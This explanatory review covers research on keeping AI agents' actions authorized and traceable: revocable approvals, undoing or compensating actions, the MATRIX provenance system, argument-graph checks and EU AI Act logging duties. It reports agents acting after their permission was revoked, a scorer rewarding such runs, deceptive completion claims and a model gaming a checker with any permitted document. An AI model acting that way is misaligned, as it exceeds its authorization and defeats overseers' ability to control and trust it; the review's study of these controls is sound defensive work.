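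*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines seventeen published advisories about three agent products. In each case, the product did something that an earlier approval did not cover. In five cases, something had changed since the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something outside the approval, such as running an approved command with different arguments.

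Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out an action should check, in the same indivisible step, that at least one complete justification for it is current. For the library, the registry would confirm that:

- the maintainer's approval still stands;
- the facts behind it still hold, including the valid key and the absence of an advisory;
- any work the release was waiting for has finished;
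- the approval names the exact file in the upload request;
- nobody has cancelled this run of the agent.

If the scanning service withdraws *s* at the last minute, the release can still go ahead on *r* and *k*, as long as the approval covers that route.

The items also have to belong to the same justification. Suppose the publisher replaces the file before release, and the maintainer approves the replacement but then withdraws that approval. The maintainer's approval of the original file still stands. A program that checks separately for an approval that hasn't been withdrawn and for an approval record naming the current file will find both, although nobody currently approves the replacement.

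The registry can't lock records that belong to someone else. If a separate service keeps the approvals, it can issue a single-use reservation for one exact action, which the registry uses up as it publishes. The reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the maintainer withdraws the approval. A public advisory database probably won't issue reservations, so the agent would have to search it as late as possible and accept a gap of perhaps a few seconds before publication.

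A seemingly simpler alternative is to tell the agent about changes and let it decide. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models whose prompt allowed an action only while its approval and conditions held. When something changed without notice, the models mostly went ahead, though in some cases their tools could not have revealed the change. Timely notice reduced unauthorized actions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 25 in 36 runs to one, and by Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 30 to none. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B still took 15, usually because it had sent the request before the notice could arrive. The check inside the service prevented all unauthorized actions by design, and in speed tests it took on average less than a millisecond longer than a simpler authorization check.

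### When an action cannot be undone

In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) explains, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Deleting version 2 from the registry would restore the registry, but not the computers of people who had installed it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
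- Whoever is responsible for the action can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The library release fails the last requirement as soon as one user downloads the package. An upload to a private test server could meet all three requirements, so the agent can reasonably go ahead with it on weaker grounds. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, someone had revoked the agents' approval to publish to production. The agents mostly published to a test environment instead, which they had separate permission to do.

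Undoing an action can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after a simulated colleague had edited it, they recovered the original text but lost the colleague's edit. A procedure that merged the two versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. Similarly, returning the library's source code to version 1 could erase a fix added since.

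When restoration is impossible, the team can try *compensation*, a further action that limits or makes up for the harm. The idea comes from the *saga*, a database technique from 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the technique as splitting a long transaction into smaller ones, each with an operation that can undo its effects. To compensate for uploading version 2, the team might mark it as withdrawn, warn its users and publish a corrected version.

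It is better to choose compensating steps in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticizes an earlier system for asking a language model to find the compensating operation for each tool, because the model can choose the wrong one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission to act under a condition should include permission to compensate if the condition later fails. The library agent could then withdraw version 2 without asking the maintainer. Actions that have no possible compensation would need explicit permission.

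Repair also requires finding everything that needs it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that if a record is found to be wrong, there is a limited list of effects to compensate for. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back.

### MATRIX: correct outcomes and supported outcomes

An agent can reach the right result even when its action is no longer justified. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three tasks from τ-bench, a test that includes customer service for a shop. When the permission ended just before the agent changed a customer's records, four of the five models still made the change in every run. The official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

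Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, argues that task correctness and *governed execution* are different properties. Governed execution requires three kinds of provenance:

| Kind | What the record must show | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision provenance | Which current rules and facts governed the decision, as distinct from documents that the agent merely found | The release cites the rule in force, and not last year's draft |
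| Execution provenance | Evidence that each task is complete, which something other than the agent has checked | The record holds the scanner's report as well as the agent's message that it ran the scan |
| Change provenance | Which decisions and tasks depended on a rule or fact that has changed | A new scan rule reopens the scan route and leaves the review route alone |

Salas built a program called MATRIX to keep these records. Language models read the documents, propose decisions and do the work, while ordinary code stores the versions of each rule and fact, checks the evidence that work is complete and follows dependencies. The code adds new entries without overwriting old ones, so the record of a failed attempt remains after a successful retry.

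To test decision provenance, Salas wrote five scenarios about company policy and ran each three times with Phi-4, a small language model. A plain search-and-cite system chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six, the three runs of two scenarios, it cited records that did not govern the case, such as a research note. One version of MATRIX also chose correctly every time and cited only governing records. Another version, which ran the full procedure even for harmless requests, accepted an irrelevant exception as governing in two runs. MATRIX used extra model calls to judge which records applied, so the improvement may have come from those calls more than from the stored record.

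The test of execution provenance used a supplier-approval job with six tasks, one of which had inadequate evidence. Without MATRIX, the workflow marked the whole job complete in all three runs, even though Phi-4 had reviewed its own plan. MATRIX left that task open, then closed the job when a retry supplied valid evidence.

Salas then changed a privacy policy after all six tasks were done but before the job was closed, which affected the evidence for one task. MATRIX followed the recorded dependencies and repeated only that task. The comparison system had no such record, so it repeated all six to be safe. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the comparison system repeated 18. Both systems' final results were up to date, so the record saved work but didn't improve the result.

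The sixfold saving reflects the design of the case, in which one task in six depended on the policy. If five in six had depended on it, MATRIX would have repeated 15. Salas also supplied the dependencies and notified both systems of the change, so the test did not show whether MATRIX would detect a new policy or find everything affected by it. A missing dependency would have left outdated work in place, as it did in Wang and colleagues' tests of agent memory.

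### The completeness rule that failed

MATRIX can also reject a decision if a required kind of source is missing. Salas calls the list of requirements a *completeness contract*. In the first test, Phi-4 produced no requests for help in 12 runs with a missing source, and MATRIX forced one every time. In 120 runs with complete sources, MATRIX never intervened. These runs came from only two incomplete cases and twelve complete ones. Salas wrote all of them and added the complete cases after seeing the first results.

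A harder test used 30 packets of documents that AI agents had put together in separate sessions. Other AI reviewers, who could not see the contract, judged whether each packet was complete. They agreed on 26 of the 30, and a further review settled the rest. The contract blocked all 23 incomplete packets, but it also blocked all seven complete ones.

The contract therefore blocked every packet, including the complete ones. A program that rejected every packet without reading any would have the same 77% accuracy, so the perfect detection rate is no evidence that the contract could recognize an incomplete packet. Salas treated the result as a failure and drew no conclusions from the comparisons that were to follow.

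An attempt to fix this by standardizing the meaning of the packets' contents did little better. The contract again blocked all 20 incomplete packets but accepted only three of the 20 complete ones. Salas had assembled this set after seeing the first failure, so even that small improvement may not hold for new packets.

The code had applied the contract correctly throughout, but the contract did not fit documents from another source. A library team could make a similar mistake by requiring a file labelled "outside review", which would block a version whose reviewer had called the same document an "external audit".

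All the MATRIX tests were small and used invented cases, most of which Salas wrote. No independent people judged the packets, and nobody measured how much work the system would create for human reviewers. Salas proposes that the next test use a realistic task whose rules and evidence come from people who did not design MATRIX.

### Admitting only arguments that meet set constraints

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a related check for official decisions, such as whether someone is eligible for a benefit. A language model drafts an argument as a graph of claims, rules, evidence and assumptions. Ordinary code admits the graph to the decision record only if it meets five constraints:

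- Each claim has at least one link to evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that needs human approval.
- The evidence comes from permitted sources.
- Every required step is present, such as an identity check.
- No claims conflict, unless the graph shows the conflict openly as an objection.
- Every AI-generated part has a record of the model, prompt template, retrieved documents and any human edits.

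If a graph breaks any constraints, the program reports which ones. The system or a person then revises the graph and resubmits it. In the library example, a draft that called version 2 safe and linked to the scan report but omitted a required key check would go back for revision.

Moghaddam reports no experiment, only worked examples and guarantees that follow from the rules, so the paper gives no figures for how often the system would block good arguments or admit bad ones. The guarantee about evidence is also limited, because a claim that misreports a permitted source still satisfies the evidence rule. Someone has to judge whether the source supports the claim. A model that revises a rejected draft could also learn to satisfy the program by attaching any permitted document.

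The five constraints apply when an argument enters the record, and none covers later changes. A team could add a sixth, requiring the record of each decision to include which events would reopen it and who would notice them.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act places extra duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems for sensitive uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and some safety components of products. An agent that releases software libraries would probably fall outside that category.

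The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

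According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people have a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of systems for the listed sensitive uses, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

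The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duty. The current dates are:

| Provision | Systems for listed sensitive uses | Systems in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 86 | August 2, 2026, but in practice December 2, 2027 | Does not apply |

The amendment left Article 86 under the Act's general starting date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides in which the Commission explained its original proposal, concludes that Article 86 has no practical effect until those rules apply. The same reasoning holds for the final text. Systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities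 must comply by August 2, 2030.

Suppose an office refuses someone a benefit because a database shows an income above the limit. An Article 12 log might include the database search, and an Article 86 explanation should mention the income limit. Neither article requires the office to record that it must reconsider the refusal if the income figure turns out to be wrong, or to list everything that depends on the figure or any alternative grounds for the decision. A justification tree could help the office write the explanation, but only if the tree is faithful.

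### What the checks cost

*Needless blocking* can be unsafe. If version 2 fixes a flaw in version 1, every day of delay leaves users exposed to it. The failed MATRIX contract shows that a team has to test a rule on complete cases as well as incomplete ones, preferably cases written by someone else.

Review workload can also grow quickly. Waghmare and Sufi found that their rules would have required a person's approval 1,904 times across 1,209 recorded agent runs in which nobody had attacked the agent, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have required approval 1,895 times, so most of the requests were for ordinary changes. Letting the agent save a copy of a private file before adding to it removed only one request. All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and newer agents may make many more changes per task.

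Sorting actions by reversibility takes judgment too. A co-author rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and only 75 of the ratings matched the draft classification. Nearly all the others were stricter. If a team always chooses the stricter rating when two ratings disagree, approval requests will increase, and a maintainer who receives dozens a day may start approving them without reading them.

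The detail that makes a record useful also creates a *privacy* problem. Prompts and retrieved documents may contain personal data, and provenance records often include reviewers' names. The amended AI Act confirms that EU data protection law applies to personal data handled under the Act. A log that never deletes anything may conflict with a duty to erase such data. The team could store the text separately and put only a reference in the log, but once the text was deleted, nobody could check whether it had supported the decision.

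People may also trust a record too much because it looks complete. When MATRIX wrongly treated an irrelevant exception as governing, it recorded that judgment as carefully as it would have recorded a correct one. In a later check of a different part of the program, MATRIX wrongly closed two of three jobs that contained deceptive claims of completion, a fault Salas then fixed. Neither Salas nor Moghaddam measured whether people examine a decision less carefully when it comes with a full set of links and passed checks. A team could test this by planting errors in well-formed records and counting how many its reviewers catch.
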